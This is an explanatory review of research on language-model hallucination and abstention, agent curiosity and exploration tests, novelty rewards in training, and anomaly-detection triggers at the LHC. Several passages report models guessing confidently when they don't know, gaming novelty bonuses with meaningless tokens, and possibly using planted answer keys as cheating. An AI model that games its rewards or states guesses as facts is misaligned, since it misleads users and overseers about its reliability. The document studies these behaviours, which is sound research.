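Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models before and after their developers trained them to reason at length. The training improved accuracy but lowered abstention by an average of 24%. Abstention fell even on mathematics problems from which the team had deleted necessary information, which the reasoning models often invented. When the team raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

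The models may have detected the problem, since their reasoning often expressed uncertainty before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they consider a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But a model that abstains correctly when prompted to must be able to recognise at least some of these questions.

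Reasoning can help with questions that do have answers. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling the word out. HalluHard, a more recent benchmark, measures false or unsupported claims instead of abstention. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder reports the rates of such claims in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

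| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | about 30% |

Larger and newer models did better, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers, which contained more claims that could be false. With web search, Claude was better at citing real sources than at keeping to what they said. On research questions, search reduced the rate of references that failed the benchmark's check from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

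A model that knows more doesn't necessarily abstain more often when it doesn't know the answer. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, in April 2026. This was a record at the time, but the model was wrong nearly nine times in ten when it didn't know the answer. If that rate applies to the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and abstained on only about 4%. These figures come from a secondary report and need checking against the original.

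### Why a model might guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explain false answers in two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that a model can make errors even if every statement in that text is true. The proof turns the model into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then

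error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The classifier's test is half valid statements and half random errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the classifier's threshold. In this sense, generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. This share estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound subtracts from this share (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers. In the 20% example, the guaranteed minimum error rate is therefore only about 8% with a million training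 examples and about 18% with 100 million.

This result applies to calibrated models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable.

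The second part explains why later training doesn't teach models to abstain. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Scoring of errors | Score if it abstains on 40 questions | Expected score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point off | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points off | 60 | −44 |

Most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, while the other might give partial credit. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question and setting it at t/(1 − t) points. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

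Their 2026 experiment shows how scoring could affect developers' decisions. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the same check improved the score of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, where abstaining earns nothing, the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two.

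### Evidence on the guessing argument and replies to it

Training experiments suggest that rewards influence whether a model abstains. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else improved accuracy on factual questions but eliminated abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead gave an admission of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before this training, then abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22% to 40%.

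The model must therefore have had some usable information about which answers were doubtful. But a model could collect this reward in full by never answering anything, and Kate Soule of IBM points out in the company's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't very useful. The method discourages this by also penalising large departures from the original model, but overall accuracy still fell by a little under 15% in relative terms. *KARL* found that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error didn't produce a good balance either.

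Scoring isn't the only cause. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through each stage of training. As Kalai and colleagues would predict, the models abstained less after the final stage, in which a program rewarded correct answers. But on questions with missing details, abstention had already dropped sharply when the models were learning to copy example responses, a stage without right-or-wrong scoring. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few such questions. Human raters may also contribute, because they often prefer confident responses, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues.

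The argument is also stronger for some tests than for others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that even a random guess beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test, whereas a guess on an open question helps only if the model has some information about the answer. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so there is little incentive to make one.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows almost equally little in both cases, but the honest response differs, so a difference in behaviour would be hard to attribute to ignorance alone.

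Benchmark scores do not fully determine which models developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. On that test, o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

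## Tests of whether language-model agents investigate what surprises them

A language model that only answers questions can do little but decline to answer when it lacks a fact. An agent built on the same model can look for the fact by opening files, running commands and reading the results. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents follow up something useful that they were not looking for, in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. The researchers call this ability environmental curiosity.

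### A solution left in the open

Engländer and colleagues took three sets of tasks with known solutions and put each solution where the agent was likely to find it. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as processing data or administering a system, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bugs in software projects. For both, the team left a script called solution.sh in the agent's starting folder. AppWorld consists of everyday chores in simulated email, notes and calendar apps. There, the team added a command to the list of available ones and described it as returning the complete solution.

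The team counted seeing the solution and using it as separate events. An agent "saw" the solution if the file's name or the command's description appeared in its input. It "used" the solution if it ran any command that mentioned the solution, even just to read the file. Each agent attempted each task ten times. The models were gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI), GLM-4.7, and a version of Command A Reasoning that the team had fine-tuned on command-line tasks.

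| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-Bench: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

The solutions therefore helped less than they could have. They raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench.

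Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. This is clearly true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but not for two of the three models on Terminal-Bench. The reported rates imply that gpt-oss-120b used 46% of the solutions it saw there, and the other two models about 63%. On 82.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in at least one of its ten attempts, so it could usually follow up the file but did so unreliably. On AppWorld, it used the solution at least once on 5% of tasks.

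The agents' instructions also affect how the rates should be interpreted. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task, so an agent that didn't open solution.sh disobeyed an instruction as well as missing an opportunity. The AppWorld prompt told agents to list the available commands, which explains why they nearly always saw the solution, but it didn't tell them to try unfamiliar ones. The SWE-Bench prompt set out fixed steps, from reading the relevant code to checking the repair, and an agent that followed them had little reason to open anything else.

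### Whether using the solution looks like cheating

An agent might also notice the solution but choose not to use it, because it suspects a trap or thinks that using it would be cheating. To test for this, Engländer and colleagues collected the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution but didn't use it. They then had GLM-4.7 sort the runs into five categories, based on the agent's written reasoning in the three turns after each sighting.

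| What the reasoning contained | Share of runs, lowest to highest across models and benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No mention of the solution | 50–99.6% |
| A mention, but no plan to look at it | 0.2–45% |
| Suspicion that it was a trap | 0% |
| A stated preference for working independently | 0.2–5% |
| A plan to look at it that the agent never carried out | 0–3% |

This is good evidence against the trap explanation, but the judge had no category for agents that thought using the file would be cheating. It would probably have put them among those that preferred to work independently, or among those that mentioned the file without a plan. The second group makes up 45% of the cases where gpt-oss-120b saw the file on Terminal-Bench but didn't use it. A model's written reasoning may also leave out things that influenced its choice.

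A test of file names provides better evidence, and it suggests that the word "solution" neither attracted the agents nor put them off. On Terminal-Bench, the team put the solution in a file called README.md, a name that doesn't suggest an answer key. If agents had avoided solution.sh because it looked like cheating, they should have opened README.md more often, but gpt-oss-120b opened README.md in 37.5% of runs and solution.sh in 37.1%. On SWE-Bench, agents responded in 7% of runs to a file whose name included a claim that it solved that specific task and an instruction to read it first, compared with 8.4% for a file called SOLUTION.sh.

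Reluctance to cheat remains a more plausible explanation for AppWorld, where use was rarest and the team reports no such test. A command called "solution" in a list of email and phone apps looks like something the user didn't intend the agent to have. An agent that had learned to stay within the assigned apps might skip it without comment. When the team told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file on Terminal-Bench, it did so in 95% of runs, but the instruction also gave it permission, so this shows only that it could. A cleaner test would hide useful information that isn't an answer key, such as a note that one of the apps reports dates incorrectly.

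### What makes agents follow up a discovery

Engländer and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and the prompt for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench.

| Condition | Used the solution |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning, told to investigate every file | 11% |
| Medium reasoning, same prompt | 28% |
| High reasoning, same prompt | 37% |
| High reasoning, not told to explore | 23% |
| High reasoning, told to investigate every file and reminded to reflect after seeing the solution | 53% |

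Reasoning helped partly because the agent saw the solution more often, but the agent also used a larger share of the solutions it saw (46%, up from 18%). On AppWorld, the agent still almost never used the solutions it saw, even with extra reasoning.

For the reminder in the last row, the team asked the agent only whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. This raised the rate from 37% to 53%, so the agent must often have been able to judge that the file was relevant once prompted to consider the question. The reminder isn't a practical remedy, because the team sent it exactly when the solution appeared, and doing that in ordinary use would require a detector for observations worth studying.

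Giving agents a tool for editing files had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, adding the editor to a command line lowered gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17% to 11% in one scaffold (the program that connects the model to the computer) and from 16% to 8% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing without looking around first. But the editor also raised the success rate, from 12% to 49% in the second scaffold. Their claim that the most curious configurations also perform best holds for the prompts they tested but not for the tools. Telling agents to investigate every file gave the highest success rate even on the original Terminal-Bench tasks, at 44.5% compared with 40% for the basic prompt.

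Fine-tuning on tasks similar to the test had mixed effects. Command A Reasoning used the AppWorld solution in 3.7% of runs after training on AppWorld tasks, compared with 6.3% after training on more varied command-line tasks. The AppWorld training gave a higher success rate on a single attempt (44% against 35%) but a slightly lower chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts, which fits the view that narrow training makes an agent repeat a few approaches. On SWE-Bench, however, the model used the solution more often after training on similar bug-fixing tasks (21%) than after training on command-line tasks (15%).

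The team also tried to teach the behaviour directly by fine-tuning models on runs with curious first turns, runs in which files disappeared and came back, and runs in which the agent had to recover from misleading steps. None of these increased the use of solutions. All the models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to agents built on newer ones.

### Exploration in bandit tasks

Solution injection tests how an agent responds to a single discovery. Bandit tasks, like the earlier example of the gambler choosing between slot machines, test whether an agent keeps gathering information when its first results may have been due to luck.

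In an early study, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, 2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.4. Before each choice, the model received the results so far.

A greedy program, which tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward, shows why this is hard. The best button gives no reward on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward on its first try with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. If both happen, the program never presses the best button again, because that button's average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. The program therefore never returns to the best button after the first try in at least 0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 35%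 of runs.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured how often an agent never pressed the best button in the second half of a run. This happened in 48% of runs for the greedy program and 2% for UCB, the optimistic algorithm described earlier. With the simplest prompt, it happened in five of GPT-4's ten runs. Some other prompts prevented this but made GPT-4 press all the buttons about equally often, so it gained nothing from what it had learned.

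Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt, which hinted that it should explore, let it reason step by step, and gave it each button's average instead of a raw list of results. In 40 longer runs, it abandoned the best button 3% of the time with that prompt, compared with 12% when it was given the raw list. GPT-4 could thus choose sensibly when another program summarized its results, but producing those summaries is easy with five buttons and much harder when situations rarely repeat.

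Newer models do better on simple versions of the task but can be misled by the names of the options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options that paid about 75, 50 and 25. In the tests below, the payments had no random variation, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The table shows regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

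| Model | Random strings as names | "Highest" names the best option | "Highest" names the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo often kept choosing an option that gave a reward of 25, apparently because it was named as the best and they had nothing to compare it with. Gemini resisted most misleading names, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task where the names matched its general knowledge but the rewards did not.

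Negative rewards made the models explore much more, even though the differences between the options stayed the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads models to expect positive rewards, so a negative one seems wrong. If so, surprise triggered exploration, but the surprise depended on what rewards usually look like in text rather than on how much the agent had learned about the task. Telling the models to explore and warning them about misleading names also increased exploration. Each condition had only ten runs.

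Making a model's choices more random is a poor substitute for giving it a reason to explore. Raising the temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that this mainly changed how a model's choices looked, while the model still learned slowly and followed a rigid strategy. Temperature also had almost no effect on how often agents used the injected solutions.

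### Longer tasks and noisy experiments

In larger tasks, agents must also think of options to try. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compared language models with simple programs that first explore and then exploit what they found, and the programs did better on every task and budget. In one task, which was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often settled early on a small hill and used most of its remaining attempts on nearby points. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current ones.

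Karim and Keon's *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested a problem closer to laboratory research. An agent had to find a good candidate using a fixed number of noisy measurements. Some of the data came from real proteins, and the researchers scrambled it so that no model could answer from memory. Because a high reading could mean a good candidate or a lucky measurement, the agent had to divide its measurements between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three of the five models used most of their measurements on retests. On an artificial dataset, another model did the opposite and relied on single readings, and all five chose a worse candidate than a basic scripted strategy did.

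When the prompt included a list of untested candidates, the three cautious models repeated fewer tests, and two of them made much better choices on the protein data. Their problem was therefore partly that they had run out of ideas for new candidates worth trying. A novelty bonus would not fix this by itself, because it can only favour unfamiliar options that the agent has thought of.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in simulated worlds without a task or instructions and measured the share of important places, objects and situations they found. For the small model Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks reduced this share from 28.5% to 18.8%. The drop is unsurprising because a reward for finishing tasks gives an agent no reason to visit places the task doesn't require. The paper also found that poor exploration beforehand could worsen later task performance.

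*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews studies in which language models explored better after fine-tuning or with explicit help from an algorithm. In one study, a model carried out the steps of posterior sampling, which worked substantially better than prompting the model to choose its own way of exploring.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's test *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of games without instructions, so the player has to explore to find out how each one works. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the test was released in March 2026, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

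GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the program that passes observations to the model and returns its moves. The foundation compares models using its Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and gave 62.7%. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what stays in the model's input during a game. An agent that loses its earlier observations has to rediscover the rules, which may explain much of the difference. GPT-4 similarly did better on the bandit task when another program summarised its results.

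These scores show that some language-model agents can explore unfamiliar environments. But an agent has to find out how things work to win these games, so the scores don't show whether the same agent would investigate something unexpected during a task it already knew how to do. Solution injection measures this.

### Novelty rewards in training

Some researchers have tried to make language models curious by adding rewards for novelty to their training. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as new. One method in Yang and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning for language models is curiosity-driven exploration (CDE, unrelated to the robot method with the same initials). It rewards a response for high perplexity, meaning improbable wording, and for disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward.

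Yang and colleagues object that a model could earn this kind of bonus by writing nonsense. Suppose a response has ten tokens, each with a −log p of 0.4. Replacing one with a meaningless token of probability 0.001, whose −log p is 6.9, raises the average from 0.4 to 1.05. The bonus more than doubles, although the model has tried no new idea. The reward for correct answers discourages this only if the designer weights the two rewards suitably.

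Other methods score whole lines of reasoning. MERCI uses pseudo-counts to penalise repetition, while i-MENTOR gives a bonus for prediction error only when the answer is wrong. INTUITOR does nearly the opposite of CDE, rewarding the model only for being certain. DACE rewards certainty on easy problems and penalises it on hard ones. Researchers therefore disagree about whether uncertainty should raise or lower the reward, and Yang and colleagues found no study that compares these methods on the same benchmark.

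*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases its exploration bonus on how often the model has given each final answer, not on how it worded the reasoning. If the model has given the same answer to a question N times, the bonus is proportional to min{1, 1/√N}. A model could still get the bonus by attaching arbitrary new numbers to the same reasoning. To discourage this, the method applies the training update only to the reasoning, not to the final answer.

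### Training models to explore and test hypotheses

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model on many related environments so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. In an unfamiliar environment, the model can then change its behaviour in response to what it observes while its weights stay fixed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to explore by training on records of reinforcement-learning agents or experts. They also cite proofs that transformers can carry out UCB and Thompson sampling. They caution that this training is laborious and expensive, and may be specific to the tasks used. In a related attempt, Elmoznino and colleagues reward an agent for improving a frozen model's predictions.

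*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems that choose actions by what they expect to learn. One of them, WorldLLM, keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language. A language model revises them after each set of observations. The agent's only reward is intrinsic and based on how well the hypotheses predict what happens. Prediction error worked best as that reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. This ranking might change in an environment with more randomness because of the noisy-TV problem.

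SENSEI trains a neural network to predict the environment and directs the agent toward situations where the network's epistemic uncertainty is high. It keeps what it learns in the network's weights.

AutoDiscovery searches datasets for surprising findings. For each hypothesis, a language model estimates how likely the claim is to be true, a program tests the claim on the data, and the model estimates again. The reward is Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the estimate changed. If the estimate rose from 30% to 90%, the surprise would be about 1.15 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for a rise from 80% to 90%. The system organises its hypotheses in a tree and explores branches more often if they have produced large surprises.

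This directs the search toward results the model didn't expect, which may differ from what scientists don't know. A well-known fact would surprise a model that had never learned it. An error in the analysis could also earn a large reward if the model believed the result. Amayuelas and colleagues consider AutoDiscovery the closest of the three to a system that picks its own questions, but people still choose the datasets.

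### Whether sampling can count as curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most current language-model agents are not curious in the reinforcement-learning sense. During use, a model's weights define a fixed function from the text in its context to probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature or searching over several possible responses changes how a program samples from those probabilities, and retrieving documents changes the input. None of these changes the function, so Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the agents explore "stochastically" instead of curiously.

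Suppose one theory holds that a new material melts at 200 degrees and another that it melts at 300. An agent that samples might propose many experiments and run them in any order, including heating the material to 100 degrees, where both theories predict it stays solid. A curious agent would work out what each theory predicts and heat the material to 250 degrees, where the predictions differ.

They propose four criteria for a curious agent and a test of behaviour for each.

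| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
| Its predictions improve through interaction | Check that errors on new cases fall after a set of observations, and fall more than for an agent that did not receive them |
| It chooses actions for what it expects to learn | Offer actions of similar value for the task and check that it prefers the more informative one, but loses this preference when its intrinsic reward is removed |
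| It keeps what it learned | Clear the context and check that its predictions stay accurate while its saved memory remains, but not once that is deleted too |

A fifth criterion applies only to open-ended curiosity, in which the agent also decides what is worth predicting. Amayuelas and colleagues know of no system that meets all five.

CDE fails these criteria because its bonus concerns the model's own text, not the environment. This objection matters less for a mathematics problem, where the only outside feedback is whether the answer is right, than for an agent that works with files or machines. Some agents do save notes or reusable programs, but Amayuelas and colleagues object that popular systems of this kind choose actions to complete tasks, not to improve predictions.

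The main reply is that a model learns from its context, so its predictions can improve while its weights stay fixed. Some researchers interpret this as approximate Bayesian updating. If they are right, calling the model a "fixed function" is misleading, because a program that applies Bayes' rule is also a fixed function, and the probabilities it assigns still change with the evidence.

Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this. They grant that learning in context can meet the first two criteria, and base their argument on the third and fourth. The fourth, which concerns memory, is partly a matter of definition. Most people would say that someone who investigated a machine all afternoon had been curious, even if she forgot everything overnight. An agent could also meet this criterion by writing accurate notes about what it had learned, since the criteria allow any kind of saved memory.

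The third criterion is the more important point of disagreement because it concerns how the agent chooses what to do next. Agents do act to get information. In an AppWorld run that Engländer and colleagues print, gpt-oss-120b reads the help pages for the phone app before trying to send a message. But it needs that information for its task, and in the same run it lists the solution command among the available apps without looking into it. The proposed test would offer actions of similar value for the task, to separate seeking information for the task from seeking it for its own sake. The second half of the test, which removes the intrinsic reward, is hard to apply to an ordinary language model, which has no separate intrinsic reward.

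Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, one can conclude that curiosity hasn't been demonstrated, but not that it is absent. This is weaker than their main claim that current agents don't explore curiously. They also cite the solution-injection results from Engländer and colleagues as evidence that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions, but those experiments measured whether agents opened a file or ran a command and never asked them to predict anything.

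The word "stochastically" doesn't fit all the evidence either. The one GPT-4 configuration that explored well in the bandit task ran at temperature 0, which removes random choice between tokens, but it switched between buttons much as Thompson sampling does. Its exploration must have come from how the model used the results in its prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 chose buttons for the information it expected to gain, because the prompt had told it to explore. Researchers would have to run the third test without such a hint to find out.

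## Observation of systems in use

Researchers running a benchmark know which inputs are unfamiliar because they put them there. The operators of a working system usually don't know this, but they can record what the system flags, what happens next and what people eventually find.

Four of the five systems compared here look for unusual proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. AXOL1TL and CICADA choose which collisions to record at CMS, one of the LHC's large experiments, and GELATO does the same at another, ATLAS. CMS physicists have used the fourth to search their stored data. The fifth, AEGIS, chooses rocks for NASA's Mars rovers to measure.

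| System | What it selects | Detects novelty | Chooses its next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL | Collisions to keep | Yes | No |
| CICADA | Collisions to keep | Yes | No |
| GELATO | Collisions to keep | Yes | No |
| CMS search of stored data | Collisions for statistical analysis | Yes | No |
| AEGIS | Rocks to measure | No, it matches a profile that scientists set | Yes |

### Collisions that the trigger would have discarded

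Protons collide inside the CMS detector up to 40 million times a second, far more often than computers can store the results. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), a first filter, the level-1 trigger, has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep a collision and passes on about 100,000 a second, or one in 400. A second filter chooses which of these to store. Physicists can never recover a collision the trigger rejected, as Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. The conventional level-1 trigger combines 141 algorithms, each built for a particular purpose, and keeps a collision if any of them accepts it, so it may reject a kind of collision that nobody anticipated.

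AXOL1TL and CICADA score how unusual a collision is. CMS physicists trained both on zero-bias data, which a random trigger records, so they did not have to specify what a new particle would look like. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) reports that AXOL1TL receives the momentum and direction of up to four electrons or photons, four muons and ten jets (narrow sprays of particles), plus any momentum that seems to be missing.

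AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, each with a mean and a spread, and during training a decoder learns to rebuild the input from them. Training also pushes the means toward zero unless another value helps the decoder. The version in use in 2024 ran only the encoder and used the sum of the squared means as its novelty score. Means of 0.1 and −0.2 give a score of 0.05, while means of 2 and −1 give 5.

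CICADA analyzes the energy recorded in 4,032 parts of the detector, before other algorithms have identified any particles. Its designers trained a large autoencoder, then trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score. Only the smaller network runs during data taking.

Neither score has a natural cut-off, so the physicists set thresholds according to how many collisions they can keep per second. In the 2023 test, AXOL1TL had thresholds for keeping 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 collisions per second. The strictest accepts about one collision in 40,000. As with conformal p-values, such a threshold limits false alarms but not misses. The limit on false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) warns that the scores can shift when the detector's response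 changes or when more protons collide at once. The operators therefore monitor the triggers continuously and retrain them periodically.

A flagged collision goes into the stored data for physicists to analyse later. The triggers don't change what the accelerator does next. The table, based on counts from the CMS Collaboration for 2024, shows how many collisions passed each threshold and how many of those were selected by no other level-1 trigger.

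| Trigger and threshold | Selected (millions) | Selected by no other trigger (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4,216 | 738 | 17% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 2,617 | 318 | 12% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 | 48 | 5% |
| CICADA, medium | 12.5 | 2.2 | 17% |
| CICADA, tight | 6.5 | 0.7 | 10% |
| CICADA, very tight | 13.5 | 3.5 | 26% |

CICADA's numbers are small mainly because it wasn't deployed until October 2024 (Quinnan, 2024), whereas AXOL1TL had been taking data since May. CICADA's very tight threshold also ran for longer than its other two, so its row isn't directly comparable with theirs.

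For AXOL1TL, the share in the last column falls as the threshold gets stricter. Other triggers would have kept 95% of the collisions it scored as most unusual. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both scores are higher for collisions with many particles and a lot of energy, which conventional triggers already target. The main gain is therefore the almost 740 million collisions that CMS would otherwise have lost, many of which had too little energy for the other triggers. According to Vami, collecting them used less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's total rate.

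Nobody yet knows whether the collisions that AXOL1TL selected contain anything new. The best evidence that its score is meaningful comes from pairs of muons. In these collisions, the pairs' combined mass shows clear peaks for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. Compared with the random zero-bias data, AXOL1TL enriched the Z boson, which is rarer and heavier, more than the J/ψ. The comparison is sound because both samples come from the same detector. It shows that AXOL1TL favours rare, energetic events, but a new particle that produced little energy might get a low score.

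*Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that CMS has since changed AXOL1TL's score. The 2025 version uses the squared error between the input and its reconstruction. For most simulated signals, it catches more events than the earlier version when both select the same number of collisions. At its normal threshold, it also outperforms a conventional trigger that adds up the momentum of the jets, while selecting fewer collisions.

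ATLAS has been more cautious with GELATO, its first anomaly trigger. GELATO's first stage is a variational autoencoder in the level-1 trigger, and its second is a simpler autoencoder that rescores the collisions the first accepts. Giacalone reports that the first stage selects one collision a second, compared with a target of 500, and the second selects one every ten seconds, compared with a target of ten a second. At the current rate, GELATO keeps about 8,600 collisions in 24 hours of running, too few to show much about what it can find.

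A high novelty score can also come from a fault. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) describes using anomaly detection both to find data spoiled by noise bursts or power failures in the detector, which operators remove, and to find rare collisions, which they want to keep. A novelty score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Searching for unusual groups

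A single strange collision proves little because particle physics involves chance, so physicists draw conclusions from large samples. Vami describes the first machine-learning search of this kind at CMS, which used data from 2016 to 2018. The search was for an unknown heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet.

Five methods scored every collision for how unusual its jets were, and each kept the most unusual 1%. The physicists then plotted the combined mass of the two jets. Ordinary collisions form a smoothly falling curve, and a new particle would add a bump at its mass. The search can therefore reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single collision.

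Three of the methods work without anyone specifying the density q of the unfamiliar data. They train a classifier to separate collisions in one range of masses from a sample that should contain only ordinary ones, such as collisions at neighbouring masses. Suppose a share f of the first group comes from a new particle with density q, and all the other collisions are ordinary, with density p. An ideal classifier ranks collisions by

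(f q(x) + (1 − f) p(x)) / p(x) = 1 − f + f · q(x)/p(x).

The ratio rises with q(x)/p(x), so it ranks collisions in the same order as the best possible detector. If there is no new particle, f is 0 and the classifier has nothing to learn. The method needs ordinary collisions to look alike in both groups, and enough data to reveal a small difference. If f is 0.001, a collision that is 100 times as likely under q as under p gets a ratio of only about 1.1.

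Another method, an autoencoder, would tend to flag very high-mass collisions simply because they are rare. To prevent this, the physicists varied its threshold with mass so that it flagged the same share of ordinary collisions at every mass.

None of the five methods found a significant excess. The largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations. At any given mass, chance alone would produce an excess that large about 0.2% of the time, so finding one across five methods and many masses isn't surprising.

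The physicists tested what the search could have detected by adding simulated particles to simulated data and repeating the whole analysis. In the two main test cases, every method was more sensitive than a search without novelty scores but less sensitive than a search designed for that signal. The designed searches were poor at finding other signals. For example, a conventional filter for jets with two cores did much worse on jets with three cores than no filter.

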